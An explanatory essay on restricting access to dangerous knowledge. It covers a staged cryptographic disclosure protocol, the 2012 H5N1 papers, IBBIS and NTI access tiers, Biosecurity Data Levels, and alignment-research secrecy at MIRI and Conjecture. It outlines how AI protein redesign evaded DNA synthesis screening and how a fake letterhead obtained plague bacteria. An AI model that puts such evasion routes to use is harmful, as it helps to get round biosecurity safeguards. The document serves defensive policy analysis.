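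3. **Check for shared knowledge.** They run one password-authenticated key exchange, with the component's number on a public list as the password. If the keys match, they go straight to step 6. If they don't, Ines allows no second run, but Tomas can continue as someone who doesn't know the secret.
4. **Exam.** Tomas answers questions on published material in person and plans a repair for a component that Ines picks at random. If he fails, he may try once more after three months with new questions. A second failure ends the process.
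5. **Sealed inspection.** Ines's software checks the hardware before loading the attack. Tomas submits his bank's design once and learns whether the attack affects it. If the answer is no, he doesn't need the details, and they stop.
6. **Staged release.** Ines names the component and advises him to replace it. She explains the attack only if his repair depends on it, in two parts a month apart. If he breaks a term or the first part leaks, she withholds the second from him.
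7. **Publication.** On the agreed date Ines publishes the full text, and Tomas checks it against the hash. If somebody else publishes the attack earlier, she immediately gives every affected bank whatever it needs for a repair.

The limit of one design in step 5 stops Tomas from finding the weak component by elimination. With unlimited submissions, he could enter half the components, see whether the attack affects them, then enter half of the remaining suspects, and so on. Ten rounds would be enough to find the weak one among 1,000. Even one answer can narrow the search to 40 suspects, if his design uses 40 components and the machine reports that it is affected.

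Tomas also learns by step 2 that a working attack exists, which was Gidney's main worry about proofs. Ines should therefore start the protocol only with someone she is willing to tell that the attack exists. If she and Tomas have known each other for years, she could reasonably skip most of the protocol and phone him. It is more useful between strangers, or when her employer wants a record of why she told him.

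### What tests of understanding leave out

An exam can show that applicants understand the attack, but not that they can be trusted. A hard exam may even make the pool of recipients more dangerous, because the people who pass are also the most able to use the attack. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the attack and 5 of them intend harm. The exam passes 100 honest applicants and 4 hostile ones, since a spy agency or a rich gang will send its best people. The number of hostile recipients falls only from 5 to 4, but their share rises from 0.5% to nearly 4%.

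This is a serious objection to using an exam as the only condition, because it leaves nearly all the screening to checks of identity and purpose. It is a weaker objection to the equality test, because somebody who already knows which component is weak and how to attack it gains little from Ines, whatever his intentions. The exam is still useful for the more modest purpose of keeping out people who would mishandle the attack or couldn't help with the repair, which also leaves fewer people who could leak it.

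Strong AI models create a different problem, because a good score on an exam Tomas takes at home may show only that he has access to one. Ines can examine him in a room without devices, but this limits her to people who can travel, and it may test the wrong thing. Tomas will use a model when he does the repair, so she has some reason to let him use one in the exam. But then the exam no longer keeps people out. When few people could follow the mathematics, an applicant who passed had probably spent years in a small field where others knew him, and a criminal who subscribes to a model can skip those years.

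The same models make her hints more dangerous. A recipient who learns the component's name can ask a model to look for the weakness, and may find the attack after only a few days of computing. If she thinks that is likely, she should treat the name itself as secret and reveal it at a later stage.

The mathematics doesn't restrict what Tomas does with the attack once he has it. A contract lets Ines sue him, but Stephenson and colleagues note that enforcing one would in principle mean watching every possible use of the information. Someone who quietly reads bank traffic leaves little evidence. The penalty also comes after the harm, and a court can't make anyone forget the attack. Ines could give each recipient a slightly different text so that a leaked copy shows who leaked it, but Tomas can defeat this by rewriting the text in his own words.

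The only firm protection is to give the recipient less. Most banks need to know whether they are affected and what to replace, and they can learn both without seeing the attack. The few engineers who design the replacement may need to see all of it. Ines has to judge those engineers by what she and others know about their conduct, which none of these tests measures.

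## Can dangerous biology be shared only with approved researchers?

Biologists who want to restrict access to dangerous results have mostly looked at who the recipients are, where they work and why they want the information. An office can check these things without testing the recipients. The first large attempt to share research this way involved two papers on bird flu, and it ended with both papers published and no checks on who could read them.

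### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The H5N1 strain of influenza kills poultry in huge numbers and occasionally infects people who handle the birds. By early 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted nearly 600 human cases in nine years, more than half of them fatal. The virus hardly ever passed from one person to another. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that modified versions could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

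The US government, which had helped fund the work, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. The board is a panel of outside experts that can advise but can't give orders. Late that year its members unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. They wanted the government to give those details to people with a legitimate need, such as vaccine researchers and health officials in countries where H5N1 was spreading. A laboratory in Hanoi that tested dead chickens, for example, would have wanted to know which genetic changes to look for.

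Nobody managed to build a channel for sharing the details only with approved researchers, mostly for legal reasons. American export controls exempt research that scientists publish openly. Details that went only to chosen recipients would probably have lost this exemption, so emailing them to a researcher in Hanoi could have required a license. Freedom-of-information law might also have forced the government to release the details. If a federal agency held the file, any member of the public could request it, and the agency might have had no legal ground to refuse. The government could have prevented this by classifying the details, but then most flu researchers could not have read them, because they have no security clearance.

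Someone also had to choose the recipients. Countries with outbreaks had been giving virus samples to foreign laboratories for years, but Indonesia stopped in 2007 because it feared it wouldn't be able to afford the resulting vaccines. WHO's members settled that dispute only in 2011, when they agreed to share both samples and benefits. An American list of approved scientists could easily have reopened it. In February 2012, a WHO meeting of flu experts and officials concluded that nobody could set up a workable system quickly and favored publishing both papers in full after a delay.

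The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air hadn't died of it, and the members heard new evidence that the details could help people monitor outbreaks. They voted 18 to 0 for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a member who opposed publishing Fouchier's, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to get that result. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export license before he sent the final version to *Science*, and granted one in April. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

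The reversal is poor evidence against vetting researchers, because nobody had tried vetting them. By March the board could choose only between full publication and something close to suppression. Secrecy would also have come late, since Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta the previous September.

### A toxin withheld until there was a treatment

In 2013, Californian researchers withheld the genetic sequence of a supposedly new botulinum toxin. They planned to release it to everyone once a treatment was available, so they did not have to choose recipients. The sequence stayed secret for a little over a year, until scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published a draft genome of the strain in December 2014. Tests by government laboratories showed that an existing antitoxin worked.

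A condition like this is appealing because nobody has to judge anyone's character and the secrecy ends once the condition is met. But somebody has to establish that it has been met, and only laboratories with the strain could do that. If the Californians had refused to share the strain, their mistake about the antitoxin could have kept the sequence secret for many more years.

### How Microsoft warned the DNA suppliers

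Biologists can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Most large suppliers use software to compare each order with known toxins and pathogens. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer there, were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that the software often failed to recognize it, even though the new version might still be toxic. They called the effort the Paraphrase Project because changing a protein's sequence to preserve its function resembles rewording a sentence to preserve its meaning. The team did the whole study on computers and never made the toxins.

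The two researchers took the problem to two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and then to the makers of screening software. They had to decide how many more people to tell. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team included people who already had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within hours. Jacob Beal, who worked on the repair at the defense contractor RTX BBN, compared shutting them out to putting up a door after they had come in. These people had little left to learn, but the team still had to trust them not to disclose what they knew.

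The researchers copied coordinated vulnerability disclosure from computer security. They worked in confidence for ten months, and in July 2024 they gave the patch to members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the suppliers' industry group. Wittmann recalls in the Microsoft Research podcast *More AI-resilient biosecurity with the Paraphrase Project* (2025) that the major screening systems had a patch within a week or two, so most of the ten months presumably went into testing and improving it. The team wrote a paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent between a year and a half and two years deciding what the paper could include.

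Government agencies and biosecurity groups gave the team contradictory advice. Some wanted the team to publish everything so that other people could check the work and build on it, while others wanted it to publish as little as possible. The version the team posted in December 2024 left out much of the data. When the team submitted the paper to *Science*, the reviewers asked for some of the sensitive details. The version *Science* published on October 2, 2025 restored much of what the earlier one omitted, and the team restricted access to the rest.

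The repair still seems to work. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (July 2026) tested the patched programs on orders they had disguised further. Two of the four still caught the orders reliably, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that it may be hard to use current AI tools to change a protein enough to escape the patched software and still have a protein that works. But Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to fail if AI tools become able to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

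The conditions were unusually good for secrecy because a handful of firms could fix the problem by updating software, and they wanted to. The flu researchers had no equivalent fix, which is probably why their dispute turned so quickly into an argument about publication.

### What an applicant to IBBIS has to show

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, controls access to the withheld material. Suppose Ama, who writes screening software for a small company in Accra, wants the material to test her program. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that she must give IBBIS her identity, her affiliation and her intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then reviews her request. If the committee approves it, she signs a confidentiality agreement written for the kind of material she wants and then receives the data.

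Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, describes three tiers in the podcast:

1. the redesigned protein sequences;
2. the same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software caught;
3. the computer code that produced them.

The second tier is more hazardous than the first because it shows which designs got through. Ama needs it for the same reason a criminal would want it. The code could save either of them the work of assembling the tools. The team decided whether an item belonged in a tier at all by asking how much easier it would make an attack than public tools already do. This comparison let the team publish more than it had first expected.

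Alexanian says the rules for applicants are a matter "not of what gets you in but what gets you out". Most people with a recognizable institution and a reason for asking should succeed, and applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply if they think it made a mistake. This is much more than the flu researchers' critics got in 2012, when nobody could say who would read the applications.

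The arrangement also has to last, so Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews indefinitely, modeled on a Stanford University fund for a hundred-year study of AI. Without that money, IBBIS, a small nonprofit, might one day have had to either publish the files or delete them. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and if it closed, a trusted successor would take over.

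Alexanian is also one of the paper's authors, and Microsoft pays for the system that controls access to its own data. A scientist who wanted to challenge the paper's results would have to apply to an organization with a stake in them. The expert committee and the written reasons for rejection reduce this problem, but an appeal to an outside body would be better.

Microsoft's account of the scheme gives no figures for how many people have applied or how many IBBIS has approved. The scheme now covers a second study, as the sensitive data from the July 2026 paper is also available through IBBIS, but that paper gives no figures either. It is hard to say whether people like Ama get access. If IBBIS published the number of requests, the share it refused and the median wait each year, outsiders could judge that without learning anything hazardous.

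### NTI's plan for biological AI tools

IBBIS controls access to files from particular studies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, wants developers to apply similar checks to AI tools that design or predict biological molecules. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, most people can use powerful tools of this kind today without facing any safeguards.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts the tools into four levels of risk and distinguishes between two ways of using them. A researcher who downloads the whole model, including the weights (the numbers it learned in training), can run it in private, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A researcher who uses it through an application programming interface (API) sends requests to a copy on the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for unusual requests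 and cut the researcher off.

| Risk level | Who may download the whole model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

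For a level 2 model, Ama would confirm her email address and show that she works for a relevant company. For level 3, she might also hold up her passport on a video call, and the developer would look for publications, conference talks or other signs that she belongs to the scientific community. To download a level 4 model, she would have to document her project, for instance with a grant letter, and the developer might phone a colleague who knew about it.

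These checks are lighter than those DNA suppliers apply to their most sensitive orders, for which they may ask for a signature from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello accept the difference because an AI tool produces only a design, which someone still has to turn into something physical.

A developer has to choose the risk level before any of this begins. Level 4 includes, for example, a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and tested against new laboratory results. A model trained on a huge range of proteins or genomes, but never tested in a laboratory, is at level 2. Carter and Butchello concede that nobody has established the best way to assign levels, and that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment. Developers may also have a reason to underestimate the risk, since a lower rating brings more users and less paperwork.

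Small laboratories would find the upper levels difficult to run. A graduate student who builds a tool may leave the university two years later, and then nobody answers the requests. Carter and Butchello therefore want funders to pay for shared platforms that host the models and do the checking. A month after the report came out, Jaime Yassif wrote on NTI's behalf that the organization would next define the risk levels more clearly and work with partners on a demonstration platform.

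An API can also help people whom strict access rules would exclude. Someone in a poor country may have no computer that can run the model and no institution to verify her identity, but she could still use a level 2 tool through a website. Having only API access hinders her less than it hinders a well-equipped researcher who wants to examine the model's internals.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

A different group would apply controls earlier, to the data used to train AI models. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that computing power and programming skill are now widely available, but laboratory data on pathogens remains expensive and difficult to produce. Several of them also proposed the scheme in *Science* in February 2026. They call its five tiers Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, after laboratory biosafety levels, though the numbers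 don't correspond.

| Level | What an AI could learn from the data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most of biology | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed access, with a log of use |
| BDL-2 | Worrying traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified identity |
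| BDL-3 | Worrying traits of viruses that could infect people | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make a potential human pandemic virus worse | Screening of users beforehand |

Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a biological model can do. The developers of two large models, ESM3 and Evo 2, excluded some viral data from training, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2 improved when some of the scientists who designed the BDLs trained it further on the kind of data that had been left out. Excluding the data was a limited safeguard, though, because it was already public and the scientists could add it back. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to restrict only new data.

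At BDL-3 and BDL-4, the researcher would send her program to run on the data at a secure computer center, known as a trusted research environment, instead of receiving the data herself. Staff would check the results before releasing them. If she trained a model on the most hazardous data, the model's weights would have to stay at the center. Interviews can't rule out that an approved researcher will later turn dishonest, but this arrangement reduces the risk because she would have no file to leak. It is expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a center that small laboratories could use.

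The BDL proposal is designed to address complaints about earlier gatekeepers. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health already decide who may see people's genetic data. Some take months, and scientists have complained that the decisions seem arbitrary and are almost impossible to appeal. Under the proposal, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write objective rules for classifying data. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would also cover private companies, unlike many existing American rules, which apply only to scientists with government grants.

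The scheme's upper tiers mostly contain measurements of what a virus does, such as how well it evades immunity, on the assumption that an AI can't work this out from genetic sequences alone. That assumption may turn out to be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the dangerous knowledge could come from data in the lower tiers, or from data that anyone can download today. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules; otherwise, researchers could publish the same measurements from abroad.

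### Would such limits have slowed the response to COVID-19?

On January 11, 2020, scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus on a public website. Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine two days later. An opponent of data controls could fairly ask what would have happened if every laboratory had needed permission first. Under the BDL scheme, the genome of a newly discovered human virus would probably count as BDL-1, which calls for managed access and logs.

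Bloomfield and colleagues answer that policymakers should lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That exemption would have covered most of the pandemic, but perhaps not the days that mattered most to Moderna. When the genome appeared, China had reported 41 cases and one death, and WHO did not declare an emergency until January 30. An official who waited for proof that the outbreak was significant could have delayed the vaccine's designers by nearly three weeks. Automatically exempting any new pathogen found in patients would be safer, and the board could restrict the data later if it had a reason.

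The exemption also wouldn't cover research done before an outbreak. Vaccine designers moved quickly in 2020 because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and had found a way to hold the virus's surface protein in the right shape. Under the restrictions, approved scientists could still have done that earlier work, but it would have gone more slowly if each request had taken as long as some requests for human genetic data do.

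But the pandemic showed that scientists can work quickly under light access controls. They shared most of their coronavirus genomes, millions in all, through GISAID, a database that asks users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Some users later complained that GISAID had cut off their access without a clear explanation, so the trouble came more from how its managers used their discretion than from the registration requirement. In England, researchers analyzed millions of patients' records through OpenSAFELY, a secure platform of the kind that Bloomfield and colleagues want for viral data. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans to use legal agreements with people who need full access to its pandemic tools.

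The objection is therefore strongest against BDL-3 and BDL-4, where each use needs approval, and against any access system that is unstaffed at weekends. It is weak against registration. Approving requests automatically unless someone refuses them within, say, five working days would answer much of the objection, but at the highest tier it would also let a dangerous request through when staff were too busy to review it.

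### What checks of identity, affiliation and purpose can detect

DNA suppliers have used the same three checks on their customers for years, with mixed results. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, they check whether the institution is legitimate, who the customer is, and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

An identity check catches people who pretend to be someone else. It also discourages people who would misuse the data if they could do so anonymously, because an investigator could trace a leak to a short list of names. It can't show whether a person with a real passport and no criminal record would misuse the data.

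An institutional affiliation is easier to fake than a passport. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacists, obtained plague bacteria by mail using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist. The supplier became suspicious only after he telephoned to complain about slow delivery. The case led to stricter American rules, but the weakness remains. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a more recent test in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers shipped worrying orders to a fictitious organization with no laboratory.

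A real institution can hide weapons work. The Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons program through Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Its scientists had real jobs and degrees, and would have passed an affiliation check more easily than Ama. People interviewed by Carter and Butchello also worried that measures of legitimacy tend to favor rich, established institutions over new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. An affiliation check can therefore reject an honest applicant and approve someone from a government weapons laboratory. It works better when a person reads the application and can accept an unusual explanation from Ama than when software looks for a university email address.

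Of the three, stated purpose may be the most useful for catching careless liars. A reviewer can ask why a project on plant proteins needs data about a human virus, or call an applicant's colleague and find that they have never heard of the project. But a careful liar could plausibly claim the same purpose as Ama, since a criminal would ask for the same files. The reviewer can at least limit the release to what the stated project requires. If Ama only wants to measure how often her program misses a disguised toxin, IBBIS could run the program for her and send her the score.

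None of these checks would stop a trusted insider. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in the United States, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had spent years working on anthrax vaccines. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and some of his colleagues still doubt that he did it. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a verified identity, an excellent affiliation, a legitimate reason to handle anthrax and enough expertise to pass a test of understanding.

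Vetting is most useful against amateurs who don't know how to produce the material themselves. A skilled group could rebuild much of what IBBIS holds from public tools, as Beal implied in the remark about the door. An amateur with a fake company would need a committee's approval, and each extra question the committee asks gives him another chance to make a mistake like Harris's telephone call.

The gatekeeper has to keep monitoring approved users to catch any who misuse their access. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limits on how much a user can retrieve at once, decoy records that no legitimate project would need, and alerts for unusual behavior, such as a large download in the week before someone leaves a job. An API or a secure computer center makes these measures possible. IBBIS cannot monitor a file after sending it to an approved user, so it relies on the agreement the user signed.

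## What should a researcher do with an alignment result that could also speed up dangerous AI?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, which is hard without learning how those systems work. Suppose Noor, a researcher at a small nonprofit, finds a way to simplify a language model so that people can read its reasoning and detect unwanted plans. The simpler model also costs half as much to train. If she publishes, safety teams can inspect their models better, but every company competing to build more powerful AI can also train twice as much for the same money.

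Checking recipients' identity and purpose would help her less than it helps biologists, because many of the people who could make the best use of her method do safety work at large AI companies, where they are colleagues of the people she would like to keep it from.

### How safety research can make AI more capable

In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, small parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. If a story has already mentioned "Noor Haddad", they help the model predict "Haddad" after the next "Noor". Their work was in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but the finding also inspired new model designs. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses two of these, H3 and Hyena. Its author doubts that either will bring powerful AI much closer, but now takes the risks of publishing interpretability research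 more seriously.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is a disputed case of alignment research speeding up AI. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI follow human wishes, and OpenAI used it to turn a program that merely continued text into a popular product. Skeptics doubt that this sped up AI very much.

A researcher may not know whether her alignment result will also speed up dangerous AI. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) illustrated this problem with two ideas from mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound for an answer instead of a single number, so users know how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, so its inventor could safely share it with everyone. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how people discovered modern machine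 learning. Soares thought an alignment insight could turn out like either one, and that it would be hard to foresee what it might lead to five or ten years later. Noor can judge this better than most researchers because she has measured what her method saves.

### MIRI's closed research program

Soares was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit.

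Fear of speeding up AI was only one of MIRI's reasons for withholding research. Soares thought that half-finished ideas were of little use to outsiders and that explaining them took time away from research. He also reported that researchers, himself included, avoided whole areas of thought because they worried about where an idea might lead. At MIRI's closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would get out, people said they could think more freely because they could decide later whether an idea was safe to publish.

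MIRI expected its policy of withholding research to make it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, and to reduce the feedback it got from people elsewhere. But Soares said MIRI might still share unfinished work with a project that was committed to the common good, took security seriously and had a strong interest in the same kind of research.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* quoted Soares as saying that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had tried to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than today's machine learning. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory behind the work. Some staff left. In early 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority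 over research. In autumn 2026 MIRI was publishing policy memos and running a channel for AI news.

The failure of MIRI's secret research is weak evidence against secrecy, since most ambitious research programs fail. But secrecy made the failure less useful to others. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some research areas, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried or how that went. A newcomer could spend two years on the same failed approach. MIRI also had less reason to keep the work secret once its leaders had lost hope in it, because an approach that doesn't work is unlikely to help anyone build dangerous AI.

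### Conjecture's policy of 2022

Conjecture, a London company that works on alignment, wrote much more detailed rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of highly capable AI, and excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company. It also covers some facts about the company. For example, employees may not reveal that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for training models faster, because that could draw attention to the technique.

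| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Only people named on a written list | Agreement from every project member and the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other safety organization | Agreement from every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and nobody can take it back |

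The coordinator has access to every secret and private project. Conjecture gave this job to its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and named three successors in order.

If Noor worked there, she could ask Leahy to make her project secret from the start. He would have to agree unless he could show that the matter was too complicated to accept immediately. Everything about the project would then be secret except what the members had agreed in writing to share more widely. To bring in her colleague Omar, she would talk to the project leader and then tell everyone on the list, and any of them could object. Leahy would settle any disagreement. He could also veto Omar even if everyone else wanted him, but should do so only if he had private information about why adding Omar was a bad idea. Members would discuss the work aloud where possible, rather than in messages or documents.

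The company justified the short lists by calculating how likely a group is to keep a secret. If each of *n* people keeps it with probability *p*, and they act independently, all of them keep it with probability *p*ⁿ. For people who are each 95% reliable, that probability is 21% in a group of 30 and 77% in a project team of five.

If a list includes people from another organization, each organization's coordinator gets access, and the two sides should agree on somebody they both trust to settle disputes. Conjecture admitted that trust between organizations rested mostly on the threat that a leaker's reputation would be "forever tarnished", but thought this was enough because the field was small. Conjecture's employees sign nondisclosure agreements, and the penalty for an intentional leak is immediate dismissal, even for senior leaders. The company treats honest mistakes leniently so that people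 will report them quickly. The coordinator decides whether a leak was intentional, unless the suspect is Leahy, in which case the next person in line decides.

These rules deal sensibly with accidents, their main target, but they also give one person a great deal of power. Outside critics pointed out that only the chief executive could see all the company's work, so employees might not know whether Conjecture was adding to the danger. Another reader worried that a busy coordinator would delay every project that needed a decision. Conjecture hoped other organizations would adopt similar policies. Many people praised the idea, but Conjecture later said that nobody else had publicly committed to one.

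The policy also doesn't help unknown researchers, because it gives access only to people trusted by those already on the list and has no test that a stranger could pass.

### Whose judgment of the danger counts?

Suppose Omar confides an idea to Noor that he considers an exfohazard, and she thinks his worry is absurd. Thane Ruthenis, an alignment writer who proposed that researchers not pass on each other's exfohazards, thinks she should still keep quiet. Researchers disagree widely about how AI could go wrong. One of their views is probably close to the truth, but nobody knows which, and almost everyone who doesn't hold it finds it unconvincing. If people repeated whatever they personally thought harmless, the researcher who was right would have to stop confiding in colleagues or accept that the idea would spread.

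Some readers replied that this is just ordinary confidentiality. Ruthenis answered that people treat the two cases differently. A friend's personal secret clearly belongs to the friend, but a dangerous idea looks like a fact about the world, so a listener who disagrees about the danger may feel free to repeat it. Only the person who confided the idea gets to decide whether the listener may share it. If Omar is happy for Noor to talk, his neighbor Bob has no veto, even if he is horrified.

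One commenter proposed refining the rule's exception for ideas that the listener later finds alone. The duty of silence would last only as long as the listener would have needed to find the idea without being told. If Noor would have found it by herself a week later, Omar could ask for only a week of silence.

An advantage of the refinement is that no colleague is free to speak sooner than one of them would have found the method without being told. Suppose Noor tells ten colleagues about her method, and each would have needed five years on average to find it alone. If they would have found it independently and at constant rates, the first of them would have found it after about six months on average. The first colleague is therefore free to speak after about six months.

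But nobody can observe how long he would have taken to find Noor's method himself, and people tend to overestimate their own ability. If all ten colleagues halve their estimates, the first is free after three months. AI makes the estimate even harder, because a model might find the method in a day if asked the right question, and her colleagues know what to ask only because she told them. The commenter was also unsure how well the idea would work in practice. A fixed date, agreed before Noor says anything, would be cruder but much easier to follow.

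### The call to stop publishing

Tamsin Leake, another writer on alignment, wants researchers to stop publishing nearly all ideas about AI. Leake argues that the outcome depends on whether alignment researchers finish before other people build a superintelligent AI, so a result that helps both groups is harmful if it helps the second group more. Leake expects that it usually will, because the second group is far larger and richer, and because a small change to an alignment plan can turn it into a plan for building something unsafe. Leake makes an exception for some research on what goals an AI should have, which is less useful to someone who just wants a more powerful AI.

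Leake also rejects the excuse that an idea can be repeated because it is already public. Few people know every published idea, so each new mention of one brings it to more people. This argument applies Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard to a whole field.

Some researchers argued against secrecy by comparing the number of people in each field. They said that more than ten people work on making AI more capable for each person who works on safety. If both groups are equally talented, moving every safety researcher to capabilities work would speed up dangerous progress by less than 10%, so the accidental help from published safety research must be smaller than that. They concluded that secrecy would do far more harm than good if it cut safety progress in half.

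Leake replied that some safety research speeds up AI far more than its share, and gave learning from human feedback as the example. The reply exposes a gap in the argument. Because the argument is about averages, it is convincing for a typical paper but not for a rare result like Noor's, which halves the cost of training.

Other critics added that an idea on its own seldom changes much. AI researchers see thousands of ideas and ignore most of them until an experiment shows that one works. A vague suggestion from an unknown author is therefore fairly safe to publish, while a tested method with code is not. A workable rule for Noor may therefore be to publish ordinary findings freely and hold back a technique if it isn't already known and she has measured a large gain from it.

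Most of the field seems to have ignored the call to stop. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organizes 800 links to work in the area, including papers and forum posts from the previous year.

### How secrecy protects mistakes

If a researcher shows an alignment result only to a few friends who share her assumptions, they may all believe it for years despite a mistake that a stranger might have found within days of publication.

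*Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) argues that researchers should keep hazardous ideas secret only in exceptional circumstances. Beren joined the alignment community convinced of the need for secrecy, but lost faith in it after seeing it in practice. One of Beren's objections is that scientific progress comes from many people building on each other's work. A small circle of trusted reviewers would soon have more requests than it could handle, and most of the important ideas would come from people outside it. Einstein, for example, was a patent clerk in 1905, and couldn't have used other physicists' theories if they had circulated only among professors at a few elite universities.

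Defenders of secrecy cited Claude Shannon, who worked out the central results of information theory in the 1940s when apparently nobody else was close. If alignment depends on a few ideas like his, a small group could find them, and a leak could matter a great deal. But several people are sometimes close to the same discovery, and a researcher can't easily tell which kind she has.

Beren proposed that people call an idea an information hazard only if they have strong evidence that it advances AI more than a typical conference paper does, that it works on real systems at scale, that the field doesn't already know it, and that it has no particular benefit for safety. Noor's method does have a particular benefit for safety, so under this test she would publish it. A small nonprofit may also be unable to afford to gather the evidence, since checking that a method works at scale can take an enormous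 amount of computing. The test seems too strict for a result with a large measured gain, but it would stop people from treating every idea as a secret.

Another commenter noted that people who judge hazards badly may never find out. If Noor withholds something harmless, nobody tells her she was wrong. MIRI's history gives some reason to worry about this. One of its board members said it had "tried paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, was safe to release. Two years later, Soares said that machine learning researchers weren't using the theory.

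Secrecy can also hide weak work. In late 2022, Conjecture announced a new research direction but withheld the details because of its policy on hazardous information. Critics said they couldn't evaluate the plan and suggested that the company show it to a small group of trusted researchers if it really was hazardous. Outsiders can't tell whether a secretive group is hiding a breakthrough, hiding a failure, or has no result at all. Donors and job applicants would be wise to judge such a group by what it has published.

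### If others already know, should you tell everyone?

*My Mental Model of Infohazards* takes the opposite extreme. It favors broadcasting any hazard that someone else may know, and it describes a secret shared by a few people as "a power play" that makes nobody safer. People who hold this view have a reason to hide it, because colleagues who believe in secrecy would stop telling them anything. So Noor can't rule out that one of her ten colleagues secretly agrees with the post.

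The argument depends on the premise that nothing is very dangerous once everybody knows how it works. One reply observed that the post gives no reason to believe this. The author answered that every dangerous process has a speed-limiting step that governments can regulate. For advanced AI, the obvious candidate is the supply of powerful chips. But a result like Noor's lets people do more with fewer chips, so broadcasting it would weaken the control that is supposed to make broadcasting safe.

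In a longer reply, a commenter tried to rescue the conclusion by separating hazards that people can mitigate from those they can't. The commenter argued that one person acting alone can't reliably tell which kind she has found, and that the authorities who could help may not share her values. The commenter still thought it was better to tell people who could prepare a defense, and the public later, than to tell nobody or everybody at once. That advice works for a software flaw, but it doesn't solve Noor's problem because nobody can issue a patch against cheaper AI training.

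### A solution shown only to verified people

Now suppose Noor makes the much larger claim that she has solved alignment. She says that parts of her solution would also show people how to build a superintelligent AI, and that she will explain it only to people who can prove who they are and that they understand the field.

One forum user reported having a prototype for safely shutting down an AI, with one step too hazardous to post, and asked who could assess it. Another user replied that nobody had a legal duty to do so and that there seemed to be no confidential network for such reviews apart from gossip. The best suggestion was to try the safety teams at large AI companies.

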